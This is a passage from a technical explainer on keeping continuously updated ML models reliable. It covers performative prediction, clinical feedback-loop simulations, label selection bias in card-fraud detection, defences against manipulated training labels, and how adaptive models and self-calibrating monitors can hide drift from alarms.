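Full resets also prevent a model from benefiting when an earlier pattern returns. Another test cycled through the same four distortions 20 times. With selective resets, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.66% in the first round to 42.96% in the last. With periodic full resets, it barely changed, from 35.60% to 35.75%. Without any resets, it reached 38.02%, so full resets performed worse than no resets in this test.

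Saved knowledge can also contain errors. When Lim and colleagues delayed the resets, the averages used for recovery included parameters that had already begun to degrade. With ETA and the longer of two delays, average accuracy fell to 28.29%, below the 35.88% that ETA reached without resets.

All these image tests favour resets because blur changes the picture but not the correct answer. The drift is virtual, so the original model is always a reasonable place to start again. But if thieves permanently change their tactics, a reset brings back the model they have already learned to evade. The bank could move the reset point forward whenever it has checked a newer model on labelled payments. The limit on total distance is then measured from the new point, so after several approved moves the threshold can be much more than 0.05 from its first value.

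## Checking the data that drive the updates

Limiting how fast and how far the model can move slows down a bad update but doesn't correct the data behind it. Those data can be misleading for three reasons. The model's decisions may change the outcomes it later learns from, the same decisions may determine which outcomes the bank sees, and someone may tamper with the records. All three problems can look like ordinary concept drift, and retraining can make them worse.

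### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank judges a loan applicant risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary learning theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Here, using a model with parameters $\theta$ produces its own distribution of data, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Each retraining therefore fits the data that the previous model helped to create:

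$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\, J(\theta,\theta_t),$$

where $J(\theta,\theta_t)$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. The loss measures how wrong a model is on one example. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

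$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The constant $\beta$ limits how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how firmly the data determine the best parameters. A change in the model must, through its effect on the data, cause a smaller change in the next model.

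Suppose the card-fraud classifier has a single adjustable weight, which sets how suspicious it is of small supermarket payments at midday. If the weight is high, thieves move elsewhere, and the new data support a low weight. If it is low, the thieves return. Let the retrained value be

$$\theta_{t+1}=2.2-1.2\,\theta_t.$$

The weight's stable value is 1. Starting from 1.1, full retraining gives 0.88, then 1.144, then 0.827. Each deviation from 1 is 1.2 times as large as the last and on the opposite side. If the bank moves only halfway to the retrained value each time, the weight goes from 1.1 to 0.99, then 1.001, and converges to 1.

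Moving halfway works because the thieves' reaction opposes the change in the model. If the data reinforced the change instead, the rule might be $\theta_{t+1}=1.2\,\theta_t-0.2$, which also has a stable value of 1. Starting from 1.1, full retraining gives 1.12 and then 1.144, while moving halfway gives 1.11 and then 1.121. Smaller steps slow the movement away from 1 but can't reverse it. The designer therefore needs to know the direction of the feedback as well as its strength.

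A stable model does not necessarily have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the model's prediction. If the natural bias and the feedback both have strength 0.2, the stable parameter is 0.25, but the loss is lowest at 0.33. The larger value does better because it pushes the outcomes further towards the predictions, which makes them easier to predict. A lender that minimised its loss in this way could drive risky borrowers into default.

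### When repeated retraining converges

Above the limit, retraining can fail to converge even if the loss is otherwise well behaved. In a related framework, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that training on the average of the last two sets of data raises the limit from 1 to about 1.155. In the supermarket example, this method gives 1.1, 0.88, 1.012, 1.065, 0.954 and then settles at 1. It converges even though the example's factor of 1.2 is above the new limit, because the limit covers the worst case. Averaging would not make the self-reinforcing version converge.

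There is probably no efficient general method for finding a stable model when feedback is much stronger. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the limit, this can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even with a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters, since the one-weight example can be solved by hand.

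Some systems have no stable model. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps in outcomes are common because people often act when a score crosses a threshold. They cite evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff below which pupils are predicted to need help. But if scores are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few people across the threshold, so the data as a whole need not jump.

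Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random among several models. They prove that the mixture is stable, however people respond, if the models come from a learning method that does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight. Alternating between predictions of 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, because the squared error is always 1, while always predicting one half would have given an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. A mixture of predictions just above and just below one half does meet it.

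Under the mixture, two customers who make identical payments could get different decisions. The bank may also need many releases to find the mixture. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly $d\log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\delta$ the allowed error, and show that the worst case needs about that many. For a model with 1,000 parameters, that could mean thousands of releases, and they note that a large platform might manage only a few dozen a year.

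Other results concern how to update when feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare releasing every small update immediately with collecting more data between releases. Immediate release works well when feedback is weak, but waiting converges faster when feedback is stronger. Waiting also needs fewer releases but more data. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) deals with noise from limited samples by letting the model settle briefly and then averaging only the later versions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the convergence proof to losses that are not convex in the model's parameters, as is usual for neural networks.

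Most of this theory assumes that only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add outside drift by letting a share $\alpha$ of the data come from a source that the model does not affect. The condition for convergence becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

In the supermarket example, the factor of 1.2 falls below 1 if more than a sixth of the training data come from a source that the model does not influence. This gives a theoretical reason to keep some of the data free of the model's influence. If that source drifts, the stable value moves too, and retraining follows it with a lag.

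### Evidence from hospitals

The most detailed evidence on these feedback loops comes from intensive care, and most of it is simulated. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of loop using hypothetical cases. In the self-fulfilling loop, a model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. Patients like this one die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. In the self-defeating loop, a model warns of septic shock, doctors prevent it, and the model then appears to have exaggerated the risk.

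Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the self-fulfilling kind with 31,269 records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. When the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death, then updated the model on the altered records.

With complete trust, a false-positive rate that started at 20% kept rising with further updates. The AUC of a logistic regression model barely changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while putting more of them above the threshold. In a separate test with random forests, updated models outperformed a model trained once on the first two years of data when the labels were clean, but did worse when the labels contained feedback.

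In a simulation by Adam and colleagues, training only on the past year's data was among the worst ways to update the model. An earlier study had recommended this method for the same hospital because it adapted fastest to a new record system. A short window therefore helps when drift comes from outside the model, but it speeds up the feedback loop when the model's predictions make themselves come true. False positives rose more slowly when the original training data were kept, and when clinicians sometimes overruled the model. Adam and colleagues describe the simulation as a worst case because every false positive that a clinician trusted resulted in a death.

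In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated mainly self-defeating loops, using data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one and simulated its use in the next by changing some of the deaths it had correctly predicted to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

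In one test, the model's threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths, and clinicians averted only 5% of the deaths it correctly predicted. After one retraining, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and specificity (the share of survivors correctly classed as low-risk) fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

The averted deaths may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly classed as low-risk died because staff neglected them. If 10 in 100 patients would normally die and the model flags nine of them, averting 5% of those deaths changes 0.45 labels. Neglect changes a similar number, 0.4, because the model correctly classes about 40 of the 90 who would normally survive as low-risk.

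The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), gives results for several settings:

| Simulated use | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Building a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 8% to 15% of specificity |
| Using both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

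Vaid and colleagues tried recording whether staff had acted on a prediction, and also tried leaving the affected patients out of the training data, but neither remedy fully restored performance. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, leaving out every patient whom the model had predicted to die worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. The right correction therefore depends on how the decisions change the outcomes. Either correction requires a record of which patients the model affected. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to keep such a record.

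There are fewer observations from real hospitals, and they don't test the full loop. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports that an early version of a widely used sepsis model had an AUC of 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment lowered the AUC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. This shows that clinical decisions can contaminate the data, but the model was not retrained on the contaminated data.

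Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested it on emergency-department records from 2018 to 2023 and reported an average AUC of 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. The model's predictions could not have affected the care in these records, so the result supports retraining on data the model has not influenced. It does not show what happens once staff act on the predictions.

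Accuracy alone can't show whether a model that influences care helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that a model can still rank patients well after deployment while its use harms them. Worse ranking can be a sign that the model is helping, because successful treatment prevents the outcomes the model predicted.

### Outcomes the bank never sees

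A decision can also hide an outcome without changing it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes feedback that alters outcomes from feedback that alters which cases enter the training data. If a bank blocks a card payment, no customer will dispute it, so the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 payments of a risky type, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. It blocks the 3,000 with the highest fraud scores, and 1,500 of those are fraudulent. Of the 7,000 it lets through, 500 are fraudulent, or about 7%. A model retrained on those 7,000 would underestimate the true fraud rate of 20% and might start letting through payments that should be blocked. If the bank instead records every blocked payment as fraud, the apparent rate is 35%, and the model learns to repeat its false alarms.

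Predictive policing has a similar problem. Adam and colleagues cite Ensign and others (2018), who studied a model that sends police to areas in proportion to the crimes discovered there. Even if two areas have only slightly different crime rates, the model eventually sends all the police to one of them, because it learns only from the crimes that police find.

**Randomised exceptions.** The bank can let a small random share of the payments it would normally block go through and wait for their labels. It then gives each exception extra weight to represent similar payments that it blocked. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that the bank would learn the label of payment $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimated fraud rate among all $N$ payments is

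$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\text{ labelled}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If the bank makes exceptions for 5% of the 3,000 payments, it lets 150 through and should find about 75 frauds among them. Each of these frauds counts 20 times because the bank let through only one in 20 of the 3,000 payments. Adding the 500 frauds among the payments it let through normally gives $(500+75\times20)/10{,}000$, or 20%, which is the true rate.

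At an average loss of €80, the 75 frauds cost €6,000, and the estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the bank makes exceptions for only 1%, the cost falls to €1,200 but the margin grows to about 5.4 points. The bank could make fewer exceptions for large payments and give those exceptions more weight in the estimate. But if it never makes an exception above €1,000, it can't estimate how often it wrongly blocks payments of that size, whatever weights it uses.

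Adam and colleagues reject randomisation for clinical use because doctors may lose confidence in a system that gives different advice for two similar patients. A bank has more freedom to randomise if it bears the losses itself, but it must choose the exceptions at random. If staff pick the payments that look harmless, the weights no longer correct the estimate.

A held-out group is a random set of customers or cases whose treatment does not depend on the updated model. A bank, for example, could let a frozen model or human reviewers decide on their payments. Comparing the group with everyone else helps show what the updated model's decisions changed.

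Hospitals can do this by randomly assigning whole wards or sites to work with or without a model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but warn that they are expensive, can raise ethical problems and may take so long that the model is out of date by the end. A cheaper alternative is to run the model silently. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. The predictions therefore could not affect the outcomes, but a silent trial can't measure what happens when staff use them.

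Lee and Zrnic's result implies that a held-out group can also make retraining more stable. The bank is unlikely to exempt a sixth of its customers, but it could give a smaller group more weight in training, although this would add noise. The group is also not fully separate from the main model's effects, because thieves who change tactics in response to that model will use the new tactics on held-out customers too.

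If the bank did not randomise, it can try to use past decisions to estimate each payment's chance of getting a label, then weight the labelled payments using those estimates. This lets through no extra fraud, but it works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, if a reviewer let payments through after reassuring phone calls but did not record the calls, the blocked payments would look safer than they were.

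### Manipulated update data

People who want a particular decision from a model may change the data it receives. Perdomo and colleagues treat a milder form, where loan applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines without becoming more likely to repay. Their proof covers retraining in this case if applicants react weakly enough to the model. But it assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, which is false if someone changes their behaviour over time to influence the updates.

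An adaptive baseline is especially likely to miss slow changes. Suppose the bank's detector compares each month's error rate with the previous month's and signals a rise of more than 3 percentage points. If the rate climbs from 10% by half a point a month, it reaches 16% after a year without an alarm. A comparison with the original 10% would signal in the seventh month. The same thing happens when a sensor slowly loses its calibration, and there are formal limits on how well an adapting system can detect slow faults. A fixed baseline will also react to genuine drift, so its alarm should start an investigation rather than an automatic update.

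**Trusted reference data.** The bank can keep a set of payments whose labels investigators have confirmed independently, and prevent the automatic system from changing it. If an update improves results on incoming data but worsens them on the reference set, the incoming labels may be wrong. The set becomes outdated as fraud changes, so investigators need to add new cases.

Checks against clean reference data can still be misleading if the model's threshold moves. Adam and colleagues let simulated clinicians adjust their trust according to the model's false-positive rate on the original, uncorrupted records. This slowed the feedback loop for a model built from boosted decision trees, but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold had risen so far that the model produced fewer false positives on the old records, so the clinicians trusted it more. The bank should also check how many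 known frauds each update misses.

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what happened to them. For each label, the bank would store who supplied it, when it arrived, which model version scored the payment and whether the payment was a randomised exception. It could then compare sources and remove the labels from any that prove unreliable. A label with a complete record can still be wrong, so the bank also needs to check a random sample of labels from every source.

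*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a medical platform that rapidly retrains its model on new scans after radiologists have labelled and corrected them. The guide discourages retraining without such supervision. A bank could handle only a limited number of payments this way because of the expert time required.

Holding new labels back for a month gives customers time to withdraw mistaken disputes and investigators time to spot suspicious patterns, but it also leaves the model a month further behind real changes in fraud. The bank can reduce this harm by delaying only the training data, while still using new signals to switch the system to cautious mode.

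**Robust losses.** A robust loss limits how strongly one extreme example can affect the model. Suppose the bank estimates a shop's usual payment from 99 payments of €50 and one false entry of €5,050. The average, which minimises squared error, is €100, while the median, which minimises absolute error, is still €50. The Huber loss treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. Neither absolute error nor the Huber loss gives much protection against many small errors in the same direction, because no single record stands out. A robust loss can also discount the first examples of a new kind of fraud, which the bank may need to learn from.

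Besides capping the model's rate of change, the bank can cap each source's influence. If no merchant's payments carry more than 1% of the total training weight, false labels from one merchant can change the apparent fraud rate by at most 1 percentage point. Several merchants under common control could together exceed that limit, so the cap should apply to the group. The cap also limits the influence of honest merchants that happen to see a new type of fraud first.

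These defences work best if a failed check stops the updates. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) recommends finding the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain. A bank with daily automatic updates can't investigate every update, but it can pause learning if the incoming labels conflict with the reference data. It can then keep the last checked model in use until someone finds the cause.

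## How adaptation hides drift from monitors

The bank can pause its updates and look for a cause only if something alerts its staff to a change. Adaptation can prevent that alert in two ways. The model can learn the new pattern so quickly that its errors stop before the monitor has counted enough of them to raise an alarm, or the monitor can move its alarm threshold until the change counts as normal.

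### When the model recovers before the alarm

*The Blind Spot Paradox* pairs an Adaptive Random Forest with a separate CUSUM monitor that adds up the forest's excess errors. Both receive each label right after the prediction. When the ADWIN detector on one of the forest's ten trees gives a warning, the forest starts training a background tree, and it replaces the original tree with the new one once the detector confirms the drift. In the existing trees, each new example updates the leaf it falls into and can change that leaf's later predictions.

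The monitor detects a change only if the extra errors last long enough. Suppose a change raises the error rate by 33 percentage points and the monitor subtracts an allowance of 1 point. Each prediction then adds 0.32 to the sum on average, so the sum takes about 156 predictions to reach a threshold of 50. If the forest recovers after 60 predictions, the sum reaches only about 19 and then slowly shrinks. Chance won't raise it to 50, which is more than eight standard deviations above 19.

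The paper proves a general version. If the excess errors last for $W$ predictions and add $\mu$ per prediction on average, and the sum starts at zero, the chance that it reaches a threshold $\lambda > \mu W$ in that time is at most

$$W\exp\!\left(-\frac{2(\lambda-\mu W)^2}{W}\right).$$

In the example this is about one in a trillion.

Larger changes were easier to detect, but only up to a point. The sum peaked at about 5 on average when the error rate jumped by 3 points, and at about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points. For a jump of 50 points, the peak was only 19, because the forest reacted so fast that the errors had little time to add up. With a threshold of 25, the monitor detected no jumps below 11 points, 92% of jumps near 33 points and only 4% of jumps of 50 points. With a threshold of 50, it detected fewer than 1% of jumps of any size.

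Lowering the threshold to 8 made detection reliable for jumps above 15 points, but a threshold that low causes too many false alarms if the model normally makes some errors. A threshold of about 22 worked for jumps between 20 and 40 points. For jumps below 12 points, no threshold detected the change while keeping false alarms within the set limit.

To find out which kind of learning removes the errors, they replayed each stream from the moment of the change with four versions of the forest: one frozen, one with leaf updates only, one that could also make its first tree swap, and the normal forest. Leaf updates accounted for 98.6% of the errors removed, the first swap for 0.71% and later swaps for 0.56%. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers enabled the mechanisms. Leaf updates came first, so their share includes errors that a swap might also have removed.

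Swaps still had a large effect on the monitor. With a jump of 33 points and a threshold of 50, it detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not swap trees, 18 when it could make one swap and none when it could swap freely. This effect looks small in the percentages because they are shares of all the extra errors a frozen forest would have kept making. Over 4,000 predictions that would be about 1,320 errors, and 0.71% of them is about nine, which can easily determine whether a sum reaches 50. But the monitor missed 51 changes even without swaps, so preventing swaps does not solve the problem.

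### Missed changes and floods of alarms

The researchers also simulated financial price series with 1,080 changes in total. Page-Hinkley, which also accumulates evidence, detected 932 of them when it monitored a single decision tree and none when it monitored the adaptive forest. The single tree also keeps learning, but too slowly to remove the errors before Page-Hinkley raises an alarm. EDDM, a relative of DDM, detected 882 changes with the single tree and none with the forest. Page-Hinkley also detected no changes when it monitored Streaming Random Patches, a different adaptive ensemble. When the forest's internal detectors checked for drift only every 32 steps, Page-Hinkley worked again, though less well than with the single tree.

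On data with a high normal error rate, the same pairing can instead raise false alarms. One stream in INSECTS, a benchmark of real sensor data, contains a single gradual transition. Page-Hinkley raised 7 alarms there with the single tree and 86 with the adaptive forest. The paper attributes the extra alarms to chance runs of errors, which cause the forest to replace trees unnecessarily. Each new tree has had little training and makes a burst of errors, which sets off the external monitor even when the underlying data has not changed.

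ADWIN mostly avoids the first failure because it compares average error rates in two stretches of data, so a short burst of errors can trigger it. With the adaptive forest, it detected 1,063 of the 1,080 simulated changes. However, it must check often. In River, the library used in these experiments, an external ADWIN checks every 32 predictions by default, while the forest's internal detectors checked after every prediction. With those settings, the external ADWIN missed more than half of the jumps above 35 points. When both checked after every prediction, it missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 30 points.

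ADWIN's success on the simulated series also owes something to a setting that tolerated more false alarms than CUSUM's did. On the INSECTS stream with the single transition, its F1 score was 0.06. (The F1 score combines missed changes and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.)

Another way to keep drift detectable is to stop the model from adapting. Page-Hinkley detected 913 of the 1,080 changes when it monitored a static forest, which has no internal detectors and never replaces trees. In a separate test with simpler synthetic data, the monitor detected every jump of 25 points or more. But after the most severe shift, the static forest was about 74.5% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest. Few operators would accept losing 24 points of accuracy on their main model to keep drift detectable.

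Most of these results come from abrupt, simulated changes and tree ensembles, so they may not carry over to slow drift or neural networks. The experiments also included three streams of bank-account fraud data, but the error rate in them barely changed, so the blind spot could not have appeared there.

Late labels would help the card-fraud monitor detect drift. If labels take a month, the classifier can't learn from the first new frauds for a month, so it keeps making the same errors. Those errors reach the monitor over the following month, even if the classifier has learned to avoid them by then. This works only if the bank counts errors in its original decisions rather than rescoring old payments with the updated model. The model is likely to adapt before the monitor detects drift mainly where labels arrive quickly, as with payments that reviewers check within minutes, or where the model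 adapts without labels.

### An older problem in factories

Manufacturers faced the same conflict when they began to correct their processes automatically. *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues, 1992) proposed using automatic control for the predictable variation in quality, then monitoring the whole system to find and remove the root causes of the remaining variation.

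The second half of that plan is harder than it sounds, as Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, explains. A common type of controller adjusts the process in proportion to the sum of all past deviations:

$$x_t = k\sum_{j=0}^{t} e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the deviation of the output at time $j$ and $x_t$ is the adjustment. Once the process settles, $x_t$ stops changing, which is possible only if the average deviation has returned to zero. The original disturbance is still there, but the output no longer shows it. Anyone who monitors the output has only a brief "window of opportunity" before the controller closes it.

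A controller moves variation from the output into its own adjustments. For a standard model of disturbances and the best possible controller, Tsung shows that the variance before control equals the variance of the controlled output plus the variance of the adjustments. In one simulated case, a variance of 1.25 splits into 1 for the output and 0.25 for the adjustments. After a sudden shift of two standard deviations, a control chart of the output took 40.9 periods on average to signal, while a chart of the adjustments took 7.6. When the disturbances tended to alternate between high and low values, the output chart was faster, at 2.9 periods against 56.2. An engineer who doesn't know the type of disturbance should therefore monitor both.

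A monitor can also track how much a self-adjusting classifier has adjusted, such as how far its threshold has moved or how many trees it has replaced. An unusual amount of updating is evidence that something has changed, even when the error rate is steady.

### Error rates that stay on target by design

A monitor that adapts can hide evidence of drift even when the model does not learn. Many such monitors use the same update rule as adaptive conformal inference, which was designed to give predictions reliable margins of error rather than to monitor drift.

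Ordinary conformal inference turns a prediction into a range of plausible values. It checks how far off the model was on past examples and makes the range wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of them. The next true value then has about a 90% chance of falling inside its range if the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference, but drift breaks that condition.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the width after every prediction:

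$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, such as 10%, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. The method uses $\alpha_t$ in place of $\alpha$ to compute the next range, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly $\alpha_t$ changes. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly. A large $\gamma$ follows drift faster but makes the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow.

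The long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever the data do, and the proof takes only a few lines. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the range includes every possible value, so the next prediction cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the range is empty, the next prediction must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. So $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. But $\alpha_t$ is also its starting value plus $\gamma$ times the sum of all the differences $\alpha-\text{err}_t$, so that sum has to stay bounded as well. Dividing by the number of predictions $T$ gives

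$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If the target and starting value are both 10% and $\gamma=0.005$, the bound is $181/T$, so the miss rate is certain to be within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions. At one stock price prediction per trading day, this takes about 40 years.

The method did much better than this worst case in practice. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and its coverage over two-year periods stayed close to 90%. They show four of the stocks in detail because a version with a fixed $\alpha$ clearly failed on them. One is the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility fell outside the fixed version's ranges far too often during the 2008 financial crisis.

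The guarantee holds for any model, though, and a useless one would meet it with very wide ranges. So someone who tracked only the adaptive method's miss rate for Fannie Mae would have seen little sign of the crisis. The crisis showed up in $\alpha_t$, which had to change to keep the miss rate on target, just as Tsung's disturbances showed up in the controller's adjustments.

### How many alarms a fault can cause

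Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, applies the same rule to a monitor's alarm threshold and works out how much evidence it leaves. The monitor receives a score $s_t$ at each step and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold $q_t$. With $e_t=1$ for an alarm and 0 otherwise, the threshold then moves by

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate and $\eta$ is the gain, another name for the adaptation rate. Such a monitor is attractive because it needs no labels and keeps false alarms at a chosen level.

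Suppose the bank computes a score every hour for how unusual its payments look, with a gain of 0.05 and a target alarm rate of 5%. Each alarm raises the threshold by 0.0475 and each quiet hour lowers it by 0.0025, so 19 quiet hours cancel one alarm. Adding up the updates over any period gives

$$\sum_t(e_t-\alpha)=\frac{q_{\text{end}}-q_{\text{start}}}{\eta}.$$

The number of alarms above target therefore depends only on how far the threshold has moved.

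If a fault suddenly raises every score by 1 and persists, the threshold eventually settles 1 higher too. That takes 1/0.05 = 20 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to 5%, even if the fault lasts for years.

To show that the number is exact, Atarmla compares two monitors that receive the same noise, one with the fault and one without. Subtracting 1 from the faulty monitor's threshold lets both thresholds be compared with the noise alone, and the adjusted threshold starts 1 below the other. Whenever a noise value falls between the two, only the monitor with the lower threshold raises an alarm. Its threshold rises by 0.0475 while the other falls by 0.0025, which closes the gap by exactly 0.05. After 20 such events the thresholds coincide, and the two monitors then behave identically. If the size of the fault is not a whole multiple of the gain, the total can differ from this figure by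 less than one alarm.

Repairing the fault leaves the threshold 1 too high. The threshold can fall by at most 0.0025 an hour, so the monitor needs at least 400 hours to regain its sensitivity.

**A fault that grows steadily.** If the scores rise by $c$ per step, the threshold has to rise by $c$ per step on average to keep up. That requires $\eta(\text{alarm rate}-\alpha)=c$, so

$$\text{alarm rate}=\alpha+\frac{c}{\eta}.$$

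With $c=0.0005$ an hour, the alarm rate is 5% + 1%, or 6%. After 10,000 hours, more than a year, the fault has raised the scores by 5, five times as much as the sudden fault, and the alarm rate is still 6%. The fault affects the alarm rate only through its speed. The formula holds until $c$ reaches $\eta(1-\alpha)$, here 0.0475 an hour. At that speed there is an alarm every hour, and the threshold can no longer keep up with the scores.

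An alarm rate of 6% is still evidence, if someone knows how to read it. The usual formula for independent alarms gives the rate over 1,000 hours a standard deviation of 0.69 points, so a rise of 1 point looks like noise. But the alarms are not independent. Each one raises the threshold and makes the next less likely, which keeps the total close to its target. Atarmla shows that over a long window of $L$ steps the standard deviation is about

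$$\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\eta\,\varphi}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the noise at the normal threshold. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, that gives 0.30 points over 1,000 hours. The extra point then equals three standard deviations after about 910 hours, or 38 days, while the usual formula would require 4,275 hours, or almost six months.

Simulations support this. In 40 runs with a slow fault that raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, a detector using the correct formula found the fault every time, while one using the usual formula never did. Neither gave a false alarm in the runs without a fault.

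Changing the gain does not remove the problem. A gain of 0.01 would make both faults far easier to notice, because the bank would get 100 extra alarms after the sudden fault and an alarm rate of 10% during the slow one. But a harmless change of the same size as the sudden fault, such as a new kind of shop joining the network, would also cause 100 extra alarms.

### Faults that look like permitted drift

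These formulas describe one type of monitor. Atarmla also proves a limit for every possible monitor that has to tolerate some drift.

Suppose the bank accepts that its error rate may drift harmlessly by up to half a point a month in either direction, and requires a low false-alarm rate for all such drift. Now a fault adds one point a month while harmless drift subtracts half a point. The measured rate rises by half a point a month, exactly as it could from harmless drift alone. No rule can distinguish the two cases from these data, however long the bank monitors the rate, so the chance of an alarm is no higher than the permitted false-alarm rate.

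If a monitor must tolerate drift of up to $v$ per step in either direction, harmless drift can hide any fault that moves at up to $2v$ per step, however large the fault eventually becomes. Atarmla calls these faults the blind set and states that no compliant monitor can detect them.

That description is too strong for the faster faults. A fault moving at $2v$ is hidden only while harmless drift moves in the opposite direction at full speed. Without other drift, the data move at $2v$, outside the permitted range, and a monitor may well detect the fault. Faults slower than $v$ are a more serious concern because they look like permitted drift even when nothing else is changing.

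The theorem is a worst-case result. It also assumes that the fault doesn't alter the random noise and that the monitor has only this one stream of data. If the bank knows that harmless drift is usually much slower than the limit, it can do better on average. It can also use a second source of data that the harmless drift doesn't affect, such as investigators' checks on a random sample of payments.

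A self-calibrating monitor can also set the permitted speed of drift without anyone choosing it. If the bank treats any alarm rate within 1 point of the target as normal, the monitor in the example accepts drift of up to 0.0005 an hour. That limit comes from the monitor's gain and the bank's reporting rule, not from any estimate of how fast harmless drift is. If the bank then declares all such drift normal and requires later checks to tolerate it, harmless drift can hide faults of up to 0.001 an hour from those checks too.

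### Drift too slow or too fast for a fixed monitor

Atarmla cites an experiment with simulated robots as an example of this kind of absorption. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train agents to control four walking or running robots. Each agent also had a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current readings and the chosen action. A rise in the world model's prediction errors can be a sign that the sensors have become unreliable.

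After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing distortion to the velocity readings for up to 700 more. Hong ran 80 episodes per condition and tested three types of detector. As the drift got faster, the detection rate rose sharply from almost zero to almost 100%. On a robot called HalfCheetah, the drift speed at which this happened ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. The size of the world model made hardly any difference, although larger models predicted more accurately. Hong's explanation is that a better model has smaller normal errors but also less variation in them, and the detector responds to the ratio of the two.

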